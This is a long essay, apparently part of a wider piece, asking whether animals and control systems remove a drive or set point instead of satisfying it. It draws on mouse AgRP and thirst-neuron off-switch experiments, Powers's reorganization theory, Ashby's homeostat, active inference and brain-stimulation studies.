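Rheostasis leaves an animal with a working drive. To see what deleting a drive does, researchers have killed AgRP neurons in mice. *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* reviews several experiments from 2005 in which adult mice that suddenly lost these cells developed a life-threatening loss of appetite, and many could starve with food available.

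*Regulation of substrate utilization and adiposity by Agrp neurons* shows that losing AgRP neurons is dangerous because the animal stops eating. The experimenters used mice whose AgRP neurons die after an injection of diphtheria toxin, and fed them liquid food through a stomach tube. These mice survived and kept gaining weight, though they gained less fat than mice with intact neurons. Tube feeding replaced the eating that hunger normally causes, just as the keeper's feeding did for the forager that deleted its hunger. The smaller gain in fat also shows that killing these neurons removes more than hunger.

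The age at which mice lose their AgRP neurons also matters. In *The mitigation of activity-based anorexia by obese adipose tissue transplant*, mice that lost them as pups lived to adulthood. *Effects of Hypothalamic Neurodegeneration on Energy Balance* found only reduced body fat in its mice, possibly because some cells survived or because the young brain compensated. There are also backups outside the hypothalamus. *Identification of AgRP cells in the murine hindbrain that drive feeding* reports that activating AgRP cells in the hindbrain makes mice overeat even without the hypothalamic ones. Hunger therefore depends on several parts of the brain, and an animal can lose an important one early in life without losing the drive.

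The nearest human evidence comes from people born unable to feel pain. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described six such people from three families in northern Pakistan. Each had a mutation that disabled a channel nerve cells need to send pain signals, but they could still feel touch, warmth and pressure. All had bitten and injured their lips or tongue, and most had had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until the person limped or stopped using a limb. The boy whose case prompted the study was a street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on hot coals. He died before turning fourteen, after jumping off a roof.

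These people presumably wanted to be healthy as much as anyone else. They lacked the signal that the body is being damaged, so their condition resembles a stuck sensor more than a deleted goal. A few severe cases also can't show how dangerous the condition is on average, especially where parents and doctors check for injuries.

### What selection can explain

In the usual evolutionary explanation for these patterns, lineages that silenced a drive without meeting the need behind it left fewer descendants. A hen that eats less while incubating may hatch more chicks, but one that never became hungry again would die. Selection would therefore favour changes that lower a drive temporarily when that helps and leave it able to recover.

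Chicken breeding offers a partial test. Over more than 57 generations, breeders selected one line for low body weight at 56 days of age. *Hypothalamic Regulation of Food Intake in Obese and Anorexic Avian Models* (Yi, 2016) reports that the birds now have varying degrees of anorexia. Selection must therefore be able to act on genetic variation in appetite. Some hens of this kind eat so little that they mature late or never lay. When researchers force-fed young hens that hadn't begun laying by 240 days, more of them started laying than did hens left to feed themselves. Without a breeder to favour them, the birds with the weakest appetites would probably die out.

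The way bodies control their set points also fits the explanation. *Hypothalamic deiodinase type-3 establishes the period of circannual interval timing in mammals* reports that an enzyme that removes thyroid hormone from the hypothalamus helps time the hamster's shift into its winter state. Day length changes the enzyme's activity, but short-term changes in nutrition do not. A hamster therefore can't escape hunger by lowering its set point through this route, because being hungry doesn't trigger the winter state.

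Nobody has tested this explanation directly by comparing how many descendants wild lineages leave when they can switch off a drive and when they can't. Drives might also persist because few mutations remove one without side effects, or because animals lack access to the settings. Either would leave us with the same living species to study. The benefits of particular set-point changes are often only estimates too. A house wren feeding its young takes off and lands about 1,200 times a day, so losing weight during incubation should reduce the energy this takes. But Mrosovsky cautions that a convincing case would need details of each species' food supply, metabolism and life history.

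Selection also favors what helped on average in the past, so a change in set point that usually helps can kill an individual. Snow geese nest where food is so scarce that a bird that gave up easily would never breed, and some starve while incubating their eggs.

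## Why does reorganization in living control systems not simply remove the goal?

Reorganization can remove a goal that an animal has learned. In William Powers's account of behaviour, an animal's control systems change at random while some vital quantity, such as blood glucose, differs from its inherited target. Deleting a learned rule about eating ends any error in following the rule but doesn't raise glucose, so the changes continue until the animal is feeding again. This works only if the random changes can't alter the glucose target.

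Reorganization needs no foresight because the animal keeps whatever change happens to lower the error. The realistic forager, by contrast, kept its hunger because it could predict how badly it would do without it.

### Goals that set other goals

In Powers's perceptual control theory, animals resemble thermostats in that their behaviour keeps perceptions near their reference levels. For example, Powers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker, and nearby beavers piled mud on the speaker. There was no leak to mend, but the mud would have dulled the noise.

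Most reference levels in a body change all the time. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) gives the example of a soldier standing at attention. A sideways push of one kilogram would swing his arm out about 30 degrees if he didn't resist, but because he does, it moves only one degree. If he then points at a passing helicopter, he still resists brief pushes, but his arm also moves steadily to follow the helicopter. A higher control system compares the arm's direction with the helicopter's and keeps resetting the reference level for arm position.

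The soldier's old target for his arm disappears as soon as it stops serving a higher one. Editing a set point is therefore an ordinary part of behaviour in this theory, and the higher goal is the standard for the edit. That goal must also come from somewhere. The soldier may be pointing because he wants to obey an order, and he may want to obey for some further reason. Powers ends the chain with intrinsic variables, the bodily quantities whose targets an animal inherits.

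### Ashby's homeostat

Powers took the idea of reorganization from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who built a machine called the homeostat in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the current it sent to the other units. Ashby used the magnets' positions to represent essential variables, his term for the quantities an animal must keep within limits to stay alive.

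When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit stepped to a new position and changed how the unit responded to the currents. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four together had 390,625 combinations. The switches kept stepping until a combination brought the magnets back to the centre and held them there. If Ashby reversed a connection or tied two magnets together, the machine searched again.

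The homeostat's switches could change its responses but not the limits that triggered the switches. If a switch could also have widened its own limit, the machine might have come to rest with a magnet jammed at the end of its range.

### How reorganization works

Powers, Clark and McFarland proposed a similar mechanism for the brain in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (1960), and Powers describes it as a loop in *Dormitive principles* (1994). The reorganizing system senses the intrinsic variables, compares them with their inherited targets and converts the total error into a rate of random change in the brain's connections. The changes begin only when the error exceeds a threshold, and they become more frequent as it grows. When the error falls far enough, the changes stop and the animal keeps whatever connections it has.

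Reorganization changes a control system when it fails and leaves it alone when it succeeds. This reverses the usual account of learning by reinforcement, in which success strengthens the behaviour that led to it.

In *Living Control Systems II*, Powers explains why the changes in reorganization have to be random. An animal that can't yet sense or control something can't know how to change its behaviour to control it. If it knew, it would already have most of the control system it needed.

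But random search can be too slow for an animal, which has to find a solution before it dies. Powers (2009), in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, recalls that for 20 years he and his colleagues had to assume that reorganization would somehow work. They found a better method in research on the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in one direction for a while and then tumbles into a new, random one. It delays the next tumble if its surroundings are getting richer in food and tumbles immediately if they are getting poorer.

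In the same way, a brain's connections could go on changing in one direction while the error fell and switch to a random new direction when it rose. Powers reports that this was 50 to 70 times as efficient as random jumps in one model with only two dimensions, and that the advantage grew with the number of variables. His 1994 formula makes the rate of random change depend on

error × (how fast the error is growing)

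### Losing a rule about eating

Suppose an animal has learned to eat whenever its stomach is empty. While it follows this rule, its glucose rises by 20 units a step until reaching the inherited target of 100. Without the rule, its glucose falls by 10 units a step, and the animal dies when glucose reaches 0. Reorganization starts when glucose is more than 20 units below the target. It then makes one random change a step, and each change has a one in four chance of restoring feeding.

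Suppose that pain or some other trouble sets off a random change that deletes the rule while glucose is at 100. The animal can no longer fail to follow the rule, so the learned error is gone for good. But after three steps its glucose has fallen to 70, which is low enough to start more changes. It gets seven chances to recover before its glucose reaches 0. The probability that all seven fail is 0.75⁷, or about 13%, so the animal survives about 87% of the time.

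That figure assumes that the changes pause while glucose is recovering, as they would under the 1994 formula. At a glucose level of 40, an animal that isn't eating has an error of 60 that grows by 10 a step, so their product is 600. Once it starts eating, the error shrinks by 20 a step and the product is −1,200. The changes stop and the animal keeps its new rule, although its glucose is still far from the target. In the 1960 version, the rate of changes depends only on the size of the error, so the animal might lose the rule before recovering.

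Taken literally, the formula has a drawback. An animal whose glucose was stuck at 40 would have a large error that wasn't growing, so the product would be 0 and the animal wouldn't reorganize, whereas under the 1960 version it would keep searching.

### When the changes can reach the target

If the random changes could also alter the glucose target, one of them might set it to 40 when glucose is at 40. The error would then be 0, and the changes would stop. An animal that ate just enough to keep its glucose at 40 would stay badly underfed, because there would be no error to restart the changes.

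An animal that wasn't eating would get only a short rest. Its glucose would soon fall below the new target too, but wouldn't be more than 20 units below it until glucose reached 10. The animal would then have one chance left, instead of the three it would have had with the target still at 100.

A change that removed the comparison altogether would end the search, leaving the animal no further chances to restore feeding. If each random change has a one in four chance of removing the comparison and a one in four chance of restoring feeding, the animal's chance of survival drops from 87% to about 50%. Scarce food makes this worse, because new feeding behaviour lowers the error only if it reaches food, while removing the comparison works anywhere. If only one change in twenty restores feeding, the search is five times as likely to end by removing the comparison as by restoring feeding.

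Reorganization therefore needs intrinsic targets that it can't change, because it can't distinguish between lowering a target and meeting it. In 1960, Powers and colleagues gave a different reason for the same requirement. They wrote that the intrinsic reference levels "must be genetically determined, not determined by experience", because the reorganizing system has to be complete before an animal can learn anything. That explains why the targets must exist at birth, but an inherited target could still change later.

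Powers came closer to the argument in a private email of March 2013, which an editor later printed with the 2009 essay. He wrote that reorganization in his model depends only on whether there is an error, not on what condition the body is trying to reach. If so, a new target that removed the error would end reorganization just as a meal would.

The targets can vary. Powers notes that signals from the hypothalamus change many of the body's reference levels, and the hibernating squirrel and incubating hen show that this can be useful. The danger arises when an error can change the target it is measured against, which the hamster avoids by using day length to set its target.

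Even a protected target covers only what the body monitors. The 1960 paper mentions radiation damage as a harm that intrinsic signals may not register. An animal could have no intrinsic error while radiation was killing it.

### Imagined meals and sacred ideals

In the 1960 theory, a learned goal can also appear to be met when it hasn't been. Normally a higher system specifies what a lower one should perceive and then receives the lower system's actual perception. Through what Powers and colleagues call the imagination connection, the higher system can instead receive a copy of its own specification, so the goal appears to be met at once. They suggest that this lets people plan, remember and dream, but that an animal couldn't survive long if imagination replaced perception completely.

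The second part of *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* lists this switch as one way to end a conflict between two goals, and connects it with fantasy and wish-fulfilment. Another way is to change one of the reference levels. A person can therefore deal with a learned goal by achieving it, corrupting its input, or changing its target. Imagining a meal might quiet the system that seeks meals, but glucose would continue to fall and the intrinsic error would keep reorganization going.

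Learned goals can also be hard to remove. Powers and colleagues warn that a person who treats an ideal as "sacred and untouchable" creates a mechanism that works against reorganization and so stops their development. This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom expect of advanced AI, but Powers and colleagues regard it as a fault and think people should treat their ideas of right and wrong as inventions and keep testing them.

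*Applying the Lessons of Bernard and Darwin to Behavioral Theory* opens with a passage from Powers's 1973 book about societies that control people by withholding things they need. Powers wrote that an exciting new system might hold people's loyalty for generations, but that reorganization would eventually destroy it from within. He gave no timescale that would make the prediction testable, and people do sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause.

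### Is there a separate reorganizing system?

The best evidence for perceptual control theory concerns skills that people and animals already have. In one demonstration, a person used a mouse to follow a moving target for a minute, with an average error of 10% of the target's range. A simple control model fitted to the run matched the person's movements, including the mistakes, to within 3.6%.

Powers and colleagues also cite rats that got all their food by pressing a lever. The rats ate 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000, so their daily total must have risen from about 500 presses to at least 20,000. This is hard to explain if rewards simply strengthen whatever behaviour produces them, because the rats pressed more when each press produced less food. The experiment shows that rats defend their food intake, but not how they learned to.

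There is much less evidence for reorganization itself. In the 1960 paper, people learned a task that required five levels of skill, one after another. Their reaction times became longer and more erratic just before each improvement, which Powers and colleagues took as a sign that the reorganizing system was at work. But the experiment was still in progress, and people might show the same pattern whenever they switch strategies, even when every bodily variable is where it should be.

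Simulations show that the method can work. By 1994 Powers had used it to stabilise ten control systems that all affected the same ten variables, which took several thousand rounds of change. He later simulated an arm with 14 joints, in which each of 14 control systems began by pulling on every joint. Random changes to 196 connections removed most of the interference, and each system came to control its own joint. But these changes altered only how errors produced movement. The arm was given its targets and had no way to delete them, so the simulation doesn't test whether reorganization would delete a goal rather than learn to meet it.

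In *A Clinicians view of Reorganization* (1994), the psychologist Robertson asked whether reorganization needs an intrinsic error. A non-swimmer who falls into deep water clearly has one, but a shy person who learns to speak up in meetings doesn't seem to. Robertson suggested that emotion supplies the missing error, since anger and fear change the heart rate and release stress hormones. He had seen something similar in people playing a game against a machine. Many kept losing, and when he pointed out that their approach wasn't working, many became emotional. Some then found the solution, while others gave up or carried on as before.

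Powers welcomed the idea but said he couldn't yet model it. The idea also makes the theory harder to refute, because people are rarely without emotion when they change their habits. The list of intrinsic variables makes refutation harder too, since Powers declined to rule out even self-actualization. He had mocked psychologists who explain behaviour by naming a drive to produce it, as if people owned cars because of a car-owning drive. A theorist who can add an intrinsic variable for any lasting motive is open to the same objection. Powers himself admitted it was tempting to use reorganization to explain everything.

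Bandura and Locke (2003), critics from outside the theory, argue in *Negative Self-Efficacy and Goal Effects Revisited* that people don't only reduce errors but also create them by setting themselves harder goals once they have met the old ones. A defender can answer that a higher system raised the lower target, as the soldier's pointing system did. That answer is convincing only if someone can identify the higher goal independently.

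By 2009 Powers was calling the separate reorganizing system "fictitious". He proposed instead that each control system reorganizes itself when its own error is large and lasting. If the body can't maintain its glucose level from stored fuel, higher systems register the problem as hunger, and the animal normally finds food through learned behaviour. If that fails, the food-seeking systems reorganize until the animal finds a new way to eat or starves.

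This version doesn't need a separate system to change connections throughout the brain, but it seems to weaken the protection against deletion. Powers allows a control system's input connections to change as well as its outputs. A hunger system that responded only to its own error could therefore reduce that error by becoming less sensitive to glucose. The glucose system would still have an error, but it would reorganize only itself, which might change how the body burns fat but wouldn't make the animal look for food. To prevent this, the animal would also have to inherit a link between glucose and hunger that reorganization couldn't alter.

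Researchers have not yet settled how reorganization works. Marken (2021), in *Learning*, still says the theory's supporters assume it is a biased random walk, like the movement of *E. coli*.

### Changing the prediction instead of the world

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference raises the same problem in a different form. It holds that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the difference between the two, either by acting to make the prediction come true or by revising the prediction. The theory treats a set point as an expectation, so a hungry animal eats because it expects to be well fed.

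Which of the two it does depends on how firmly it holds the expectation. In a simple version of the mathematics, its prediction is a weighted average:

prediction = (a × expectation + b × reading)/(a + b)

where a and b are the weights it gives to its expectation and to its senses. Suppose it expects a glucose level of 100 and its sensors report 40. If a is 9 and b is 1, it predicts 94, and the gap of 54 pushes it to eat. If a is 1 and b is 9, it predicts 46, and the gap of 6 gives it little reason to do anything.

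Learning makes this worse. If the animal updated its expectation from experience, a long famine would teach it to expect a level of 40, and it would no longer treat starvation as an error. Ordinary learning therefore must not be able to change the expectation of being well fed, just as reorganization must not be able to change the glucose target.

Critics of Friston's approach make a similar point with the dark-room problem. If animals try to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it will surprise them. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, answer that surprise depends on what an animal expects, so a dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that evolution or development has prepared to live in one. They compare entering a dark room to arriving at a football match and finding the ground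 empty, which would surprise you even though very little is happening.

The theory measures the surprise of an observation as minus the natural logarithm of its expected probability. Suppose an animal expects to see five outdoor scenes about equally often and gives darkness a probability of 0.01. Each outdoor scene then has a surprise of about 1.6, and darkness has a surprise of 4.6 for as long as it lasts, so the animal should leave a dark room. But if it stayed long enough to learn to expect darkness with a probability of 0.9, the surprise there would fall to about 0.1, lower than anywhere else, and the animal should then stay.

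The football example has the same weakness. As Friston and colleagues say, you stop being surprised without seeing any football once you find an explanation, such as having come on the wrong day. If a hungry animal were satisfied with an explanation for its hunger, it would starve.

In *What Do Predictive Coders Want?*, Klein (2018) argues that the dark-room problem is serious. He finds that solutions relying on the brain's predictive machinery either conflict with the evidence or require too much computation. He says Friston's general principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that isn't literally true of real animals. If an animal acts to fulfil an expectation that no evidence can change, that expectation also looks very much like a desire. Calling it a prediction doesn't explain why the animal has it, and Friston and colleagues, like Powers, have to leave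 much of that explanation to evolution.

Later versions of active inference also favour actions that reduce uncertainty, which would give an animal a reason to turn on the light or look outside. But the animal could satisfy its curiosity and still starve unless it expected to be fed.

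## Given a switch, do animals turn the drive off?

Mice learn to press a lever that switches off their thirst neurons, but mice with a similar switch for their hunger neurons don't learn to use it. In most of these experiments, the drive didn't reflect a real need, because researchers had made well-watered mice thirsty or well-fed mice hungry. Nobody seems to have offered a dehydrated mouse a choice between water and a switch that turns off its thirst.

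The experiments use optogenetics, a way of controlling chosen neurons with light. Researchers give the neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and run an optical fibre into the brain. Depending on the protein, light from the fibre either makes the neurons fire or silences them.

### Switching off thirst

In 2017, Allen and colleagues deprived mice of water for 48 hours and genetically tagged the neurons that became active in the median preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, so that they could control those neurons with light. After the mice had drunk their fill, they quickly began to drink again when the light came on and stopped when it went off. They drank more at higher pulse rates and would also press a lever for water. In the control mice, the researchers tagged neurons that were active when the animals weren't thirsty, and light on those neurons never made them drink.

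Allen and colleagues then let the mice turn off the light by pressing a lever. The light pulsed 20 times a second, and each press stopped it for 20 seconds. Over several half-hour sessions, five mice with tagged thirst neurons learned to press vigorously, and five controls didn't. Ninety well-timed presses would have kept the light off for a whole session. The mice kept pressing to the end, with no sign of having had enough. They also got more breaks when the light pulsed faster, which suggests that stronger thirst is more unpleasant.

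In *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement* (2017), Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues gave mice a switch that turned off thirst neurons in three connected brain regions. The first two regions in the table monitor the blood directly and send signals to the third.

| Region | Mice with light-sensitive thirst neurons | Controls | Average presses to pause the light |
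|---|---|---|---|
| Subfornical organ | 10 | 4 | 169 |
| Organum vasculosum | 8 | 4 | 134 |
| Median preoptic nucleus | 8 | 4 | 850 |

The controls pressed little or not at all. Leib and colleagues think the median preoptic nucleus had the strongest effect because it combines the signals from the other two.

Besides making the mice thirsty, the light raised their blood pressure, which probably helps a dehydrated animal keep its blood circulating. When Leib and colleagues stimulated three pathways leading out of the median preoptic nucleus one at a time, all three made mice drink, but mice avoided the light only on the two that also raised blood pressure. An urge to drink may therefore not always be unpleasant, and the mice in the main experiment may have been escaping the effects on their circulation as well as their thirst.

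Mice didn't press the lever to stop light stimulation of any single pathway, even the two whose stimulation they avoided. Leib and colleagues suggest that the unpleasant signal is too weak when divided among several routes. An animal can evidently dislike a state enough to move away from it but not enough to learn a new action that ends it.

A thirsty animal normally quiets these neurons by drinking. Allen and colleagues recorded them in five thirsty mice and found that their activity fell within about a minute when the mice could drink freely. When the mice had to press a lever for each portion of water, the fall took many minutes, and longer still when each portion required six presses. Licking an empty bottle or pressing a lever that delivered no water had no effect. The neurons seem to track how much water an animal has drunk, so relief normally comes in proportion to drinking, whereas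 the off switch gave the mice that relief at once.

### Relief or attraction?

Psychologists have two main explanations of how deprivation motivates an animal. In Clark Hull's 1943 drive-reduction account, hunger and thirst are unpleasant, and animals learn to repeat whatever relieves them, a process called negative reinforcement. In the incentive account, deprivation makes food and water more attractive, as when a meal tastes better to a hungry person. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* points out that this would help an animal survive a shortage by drawing it to energy-rich food.

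Both processes probably operate in ordinary eating and drinking, but they give an animal different reasons to use an off switch. An animal is better off switching off hunger that is only a discomfort, just as a drive that only punishes is never better than no drive. If hunger only makes food more enjoyable, switching it off relieves no discomfort and makes the next meal less enjoyable, so the animal might even work to turn it up.

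Mice pressed to pause the stimulation of their thirst neurons, as the relief account predicts. The incentive account would explain why stimulated mice worked for water, but not why they worked for a pause.

### A switch for hunger

The main hunger experiments concern AgRP neurons, the cells whose loss can make an adult mouse starve beside its food. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) stimulated these neurons in well-fed mice and paused the stimulation for 20 seconds each time a mouse poked its nose into a port or pressed a lever. The nine mice given the port poked less as the sessions went on. The eight given the lever had already learned to press it for food, but they didn't learn to press it for a pause either.

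*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016) confirmed this with six more mice. The break was the same 20 seconds, and the mice had several two-hour training sessions to discover it.

Betley and colleagues also tried something closer to deleting a real drive. They kept seven mice short of food and let them switch off their AgRP neurons, which help to produce hunger. Each nose poke silenced the neurons for 60 seconds. These mice also poked less over successive sessions.

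Chen and colleagues then reversed the switch, so that each press of a lever started five seconds of stimulation. Six mice spent three nights with the lever and as much food as they wanted. In later tests of two and a half hours, they pressed this lever far more often than a second one that did nothing. They alternated between pressing and eating. In effect, they made themselves hungrier, eating 1.5 grams on average, compared with 0.39 grams when the lever triggered no stimulation.

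These mice still pressed when Chen and colleagues took the food away for a test. But another six mice, trained with no food present, hardly pressed at all, no more than mice without the light-sensitive protein. AgRP activity therefore doesn't seem to be pleasant in itself. The first group had apparently learned to value it because it had made their food more rewarding.

This is good evidence for the incentive account, since animals don't usually work to start something they find unpleasant. It is also the opposite of deleting a drive, because the mice made themselves hungrier than their bodies required when they had a way to.

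### Is hunger unpleasant or not?

Betley and colleagues nevertheless found several signs that AgRP activity is unpleasant. Eight well-fed mice ate one flavour of calorie-free gel while the light stimulated their AgRP neurons and another flavour without the light. They later liked the first flavour less than before, while six control mice showed no such change. In another test, 12 mice could walk between two compartments, and the light came on whenever they entered one of them. Over seven sessions they came to avoid that compartment.

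Silencing the neurons had the opposite effect. Twenty food-restricted mice came to spend more time in a compartment where a drug had silenced their AgRP neurons, even though it contained no food. Nine well-fed mice given the same treatment showed no such preference, presumably because they had little hunger to relieve.

The discomfort appears to be mild. Stimulating AgRP neurons didn't put mice off a new taste the way a nausea-causing drug does, and it didn't weaken their preference for a place where they had received cocaine. Ten mice that received the stimulation in one compartment, and couldn't control it by moving, didn't reliably avoid that compartment afterwards. The stimulation could change where a mouse spent its time, but it wasn't strong enough for the mouse to learn to press a lever.

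Timing may matter as much as strength. Chen and colleagues stimulated AgRP neurons with light for an hour with no food present, then switched off the light and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and delaying the food by 30 minutes only modestly reduced the effect of a longer stimulation. In four mice, the researchers stimulated thirst neurons for an hour in the same way and found no effect on how much the animals drank afterwards.

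A 20-second break therefore ends artificial thirst but may barely reduce artificial hunger, which continues elsewhere in the brain after the AgRP neurons go quiet. This could also explain why hungry mice didn't poke to silence the neurons for 60 seconds. The switch may have turned off the neurons without usefully reducing the hunger. If so, the mice's failure to press it is weak evidence about whether they would delete hunger if they could do it quickly and completely.

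Chen and colleagues reconcile their results with Betley's in a related way. Betley measured how mice responded while AgRP neurons were firing and there was no real food. Chen measured the effects that remained after the firing had stopped, which is closer to a normal meal. AgRP neurons fall silent within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite. On this view, the neurons' activity could be unpleasant during the search for food and still make food more attractive once the mouse finds it. The review *Obesity* concludes more simply that the experience may depend on whether food is available.

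The flavour experiments suggest that availability is only part of the answer. Both groups used calorie-free gels, but Betley's mice ate the gel during stimulation and liked its flavour less afterwards, while Chen's eight mice ate it just after stimulation and liked it more. Chen and colleagues take their result as evidence that hunger makes food more appealing. A supporter of the relief account could reply that the gel arrived just as an unpleasant signal stopped, so the mice associated its flavour with relief. But relief is a weaker explanation for the mice that pressed a lever to start the signal.

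Betley's strongest evidence that relief matters comes from an experiment in which eating couldn't quiet the hunger neurons, called AgRP neurons. Eleven well-fed mice could press a lever for food pellets, and each pellet required seven more presses than the last. Light kept stimulating their AgRP neurons while the lever was available and for 80 minutes afterwards. In the first session, the well-fed mice pressed about as much as a group of 11 food-restricted mice. By the fifteenth session, they pressed little more than they did without stimulation, while the food-restricted mice were still pressing heavily.

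The stimulated mice did not keep pressing for food, which suggests that AgRP neurons do more than make food attractive. Betley and colleagues conclude that food lost some of its value because it no longer reduced the neurons' activity. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, a meal that leaves the drive unchanged at 60 produces no reward. But under the same stimulation, mice still ate as much as ever when the food was free. Relief seems to help a mouse learn which efforts are worthwhile, but the mouse can eat food in front of it without that learning.

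A mouse may also take a sudden drop in hunger as a sign that food is nearby. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023) silenced the AgRP neurons of fasted mice in a distinctive box with no food. When the mice were later well fed, they ate more breakfast cereal in that box than in another familiar one. Silencing the neurons had made the box seem like a place to eat, although the mice had never eaten there. A hungry mouse that found an off switch might therefore treat the drop in hunger as a cue to look for food, at least until the search repeatedly failed.

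### Water that never reaches the blood

An animal can also quiet its thirst neurons without a laser, by drinking, which relieves thirst long before the body has absorbed the water. Zachary Knight, whose laboratory ran the Leib and Chen experiments, told Scientific American that the brain first uses a fast signal from the mouth or throat to estimate how much the animal has drunk. A slower signal from the gut confirms the estimate a few minutes later.

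In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks water but doesn't absorb it. The more the animal drank, the more the activity of its thirst neurons still fell, and they stayed quiet for tens of minutes after it stopped. Licking or swallowing alone didn't have the same effect, so water had to pass through the mouth.

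Sham drinking resembles the thermostat with a biased sensor. The drive falls as if the need were about to be met, but the body remains dehydrated. Liu and colleagues found, however, that the effect faded when they repeated the procedure. The brain had apparently learned from past drinking that water in the mouth leads to rehydration, and it stopped relying on that cue when rehydration didn't follow. Further experiments with concentrated salt water showed that this learning can work in either direction.

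*The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Francisco, describes the same pattern in rats and probably covers the same research. It also reports that the early feeling of fullness from food depends on detecting calories in the mouth, and that sweetness alone isn't enough. If so, a calorie-free sweetener would be a poor way to fool the system even once.

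The brain can correct the false signal only because something else still registers the body's true state. Learning changes how much a mouthful of water counts, but it has to leave the body's measure of its own fluids unchanged, just as reorganization had to with the glucose target.

The correction takes time, so a dehydrated animal could be misled for the first few drinks. This probably does little harm outside a laboratory, because water that enters an animal's mouth there almost always reaches its blood.

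### Choosing stimulation over food

Older electrode experiments come closer to making animals choose between a signal and a need. After Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, researchers found that animals would also press a lever for stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, where the current can make them eat. Leib and colleagues explain that this was a problem for the drive-reduction account, because if hunger is unpleasant and the current produces hunger, a rat should avoid the current. But an electrode activates many kinds of cell at once, and the cells that made the rats eat may not have been the ones that made them press the lever.

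In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy made rats choose between brain stimulation and food. The rats could get food only during a limited period each day, when they could press one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation so persistently that they didn't eat enough to stay alive.

These rats had a real need, and food was available, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the off-switch studies. But the lever gave them a separate reward strong enough to outweigh food, rather than removing their hunger or giving them a break from it. This is wireheading, not deleting a drive, though the effect on the body was the same.

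The limited feeding time also made the choice unusually harsh, because a rat that spent an hour on the wrong lever couldn't make up for it later in the day. Nothing in its evolutionary past would have prepared it for a reward that arrived instantly and never ran out. The experiment shows that a hungry animal can follow a signal even when doing so harms its body, but not how often an animal would do this if food were always available, or whether relief from hunger would be as tempting as the current.

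### Water or the switch?

The thirst experiments can't show what an animal would give up to end a drive, because the mice already had enough water and gave up nothing by ending their thirst. An agent that judged the future by its signal would press the lever to end the discomfort. An agent that wanted only to stay hydrated would also press it if the false thirst would otherwise make it waste time drinking.

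The two standards would give different results for a dehydrated mouse. Switching off its thirst neurons would remove the discomfort but leave it in danger, while drinking would remove both. Researchers already have the means to build such a switch. When Allen and colleagues silenced the tagged neurons in water-deprived mice, the mice drank less in a seven-and-a-half-minute test. But the researchers controlled the light that silenced the neurons. They didn't give the mice a lever to turn it on or test whether the mice would choose it over water.

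If relief is all that matters to a mouse, Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts that a mouse with a thirst of 60 should leave three 20-unit drinks untouched when a switch can keep its thirst at 0 for as long as it wants. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example, where, with a discount factor of 0.9, three meals were worth 54.2 to an animal with a drive of 60, and ending the drive at once was worth 60.

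A brief switch has a different value. Suppose that it silences the thirst for one step, after which the full 60 returns and the mouse takes its three drinks. The total is

60 − 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 60 + 0.81 × 40 + 0.729 × 20) = 49.9

This is less than the 54.2 from drinking straight away, because the break only postpones the drinks. A mouse that learned purely from relief should therefore ignore a switch that gave it only one short break, but prefer one that let it keep renewing the break. An experimenter could test this by varying how long the breaks last and how many a mouse can earn.

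Drinking may also give pleasure that the switch doesn't. In *Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals*, Yuki Oka's team at the California Institute of Technology used a fast dopamine sensor to examine whether quenching thirst itself activates the brain's reward circuits. In The Scientist's *Why Does Drinking Water Feel So Rewarding When One Is Parched*, Oka describes satiation and the rewarding feeling of drinking as separable. If they are, a thirsty mouse might prefer water even to a switch that gave equal relief, because it would also enjoy the water. But it might enjoy water less once the switch had removed its thirst, so which one it tried first could affect which it came to prefer.

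The switch might not remove all of a mouse's thirst. Shining light on one group of neurons leaves other signs of dehydration in place, including whatever signals reach the rest of the brain from the blood and a dry mouth. A mouse that went back to the water might be responding to those signals rather than rejecting the switch.

Choosing the switch would be just as hard to interpret on the first day. A mouse can't know that the lever leaves it dehydrated, so it might mistake the relief for the effect of a drink. Liu's animals made a similar mistake and corrected it with experience. But they learned to discount a cue from the mouth, whereas light acts directly on the thirst neurons, so mice using the lever might never make the same correction. Researchers would have to repeat the choice over many days, giving the mice water between sessions to keep them safe, and see whether they returned to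 the lever once they had experienced what followed.

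## Do people lower a goal or an appetite instead of meeting it?

People often lower a goal after missing it, but they are less likely to do so when something else they want depends on it. They also take drugs that reduce an appetite, usually because the appetite interferes with another goal, such as better health. Unlike the mice with levers, people can give reasons for these changes, but their goals can also shift without their noticing.

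### Would closing the gap be enough?

In the 1980s, some psychologists who study motivation at work adopted control theory, which holds that people compare their performance with a goal and act to reduce the difference. Locke (1991), in *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory*, objected that if people mainly wanted to remove the difference, they could do so much more easily by lowering the goal to what they had already achieved. It would be even better for them to have no goals at all, since any performance would then be as good as any other. Locke thought people clearly do not usually behave this way, since they choose goals above their present performance and so create the difference themselves.

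The person Locke describes resembles the hedonistic forager whose scores ran from −1 to 0, which could do no better than silence its hunger.

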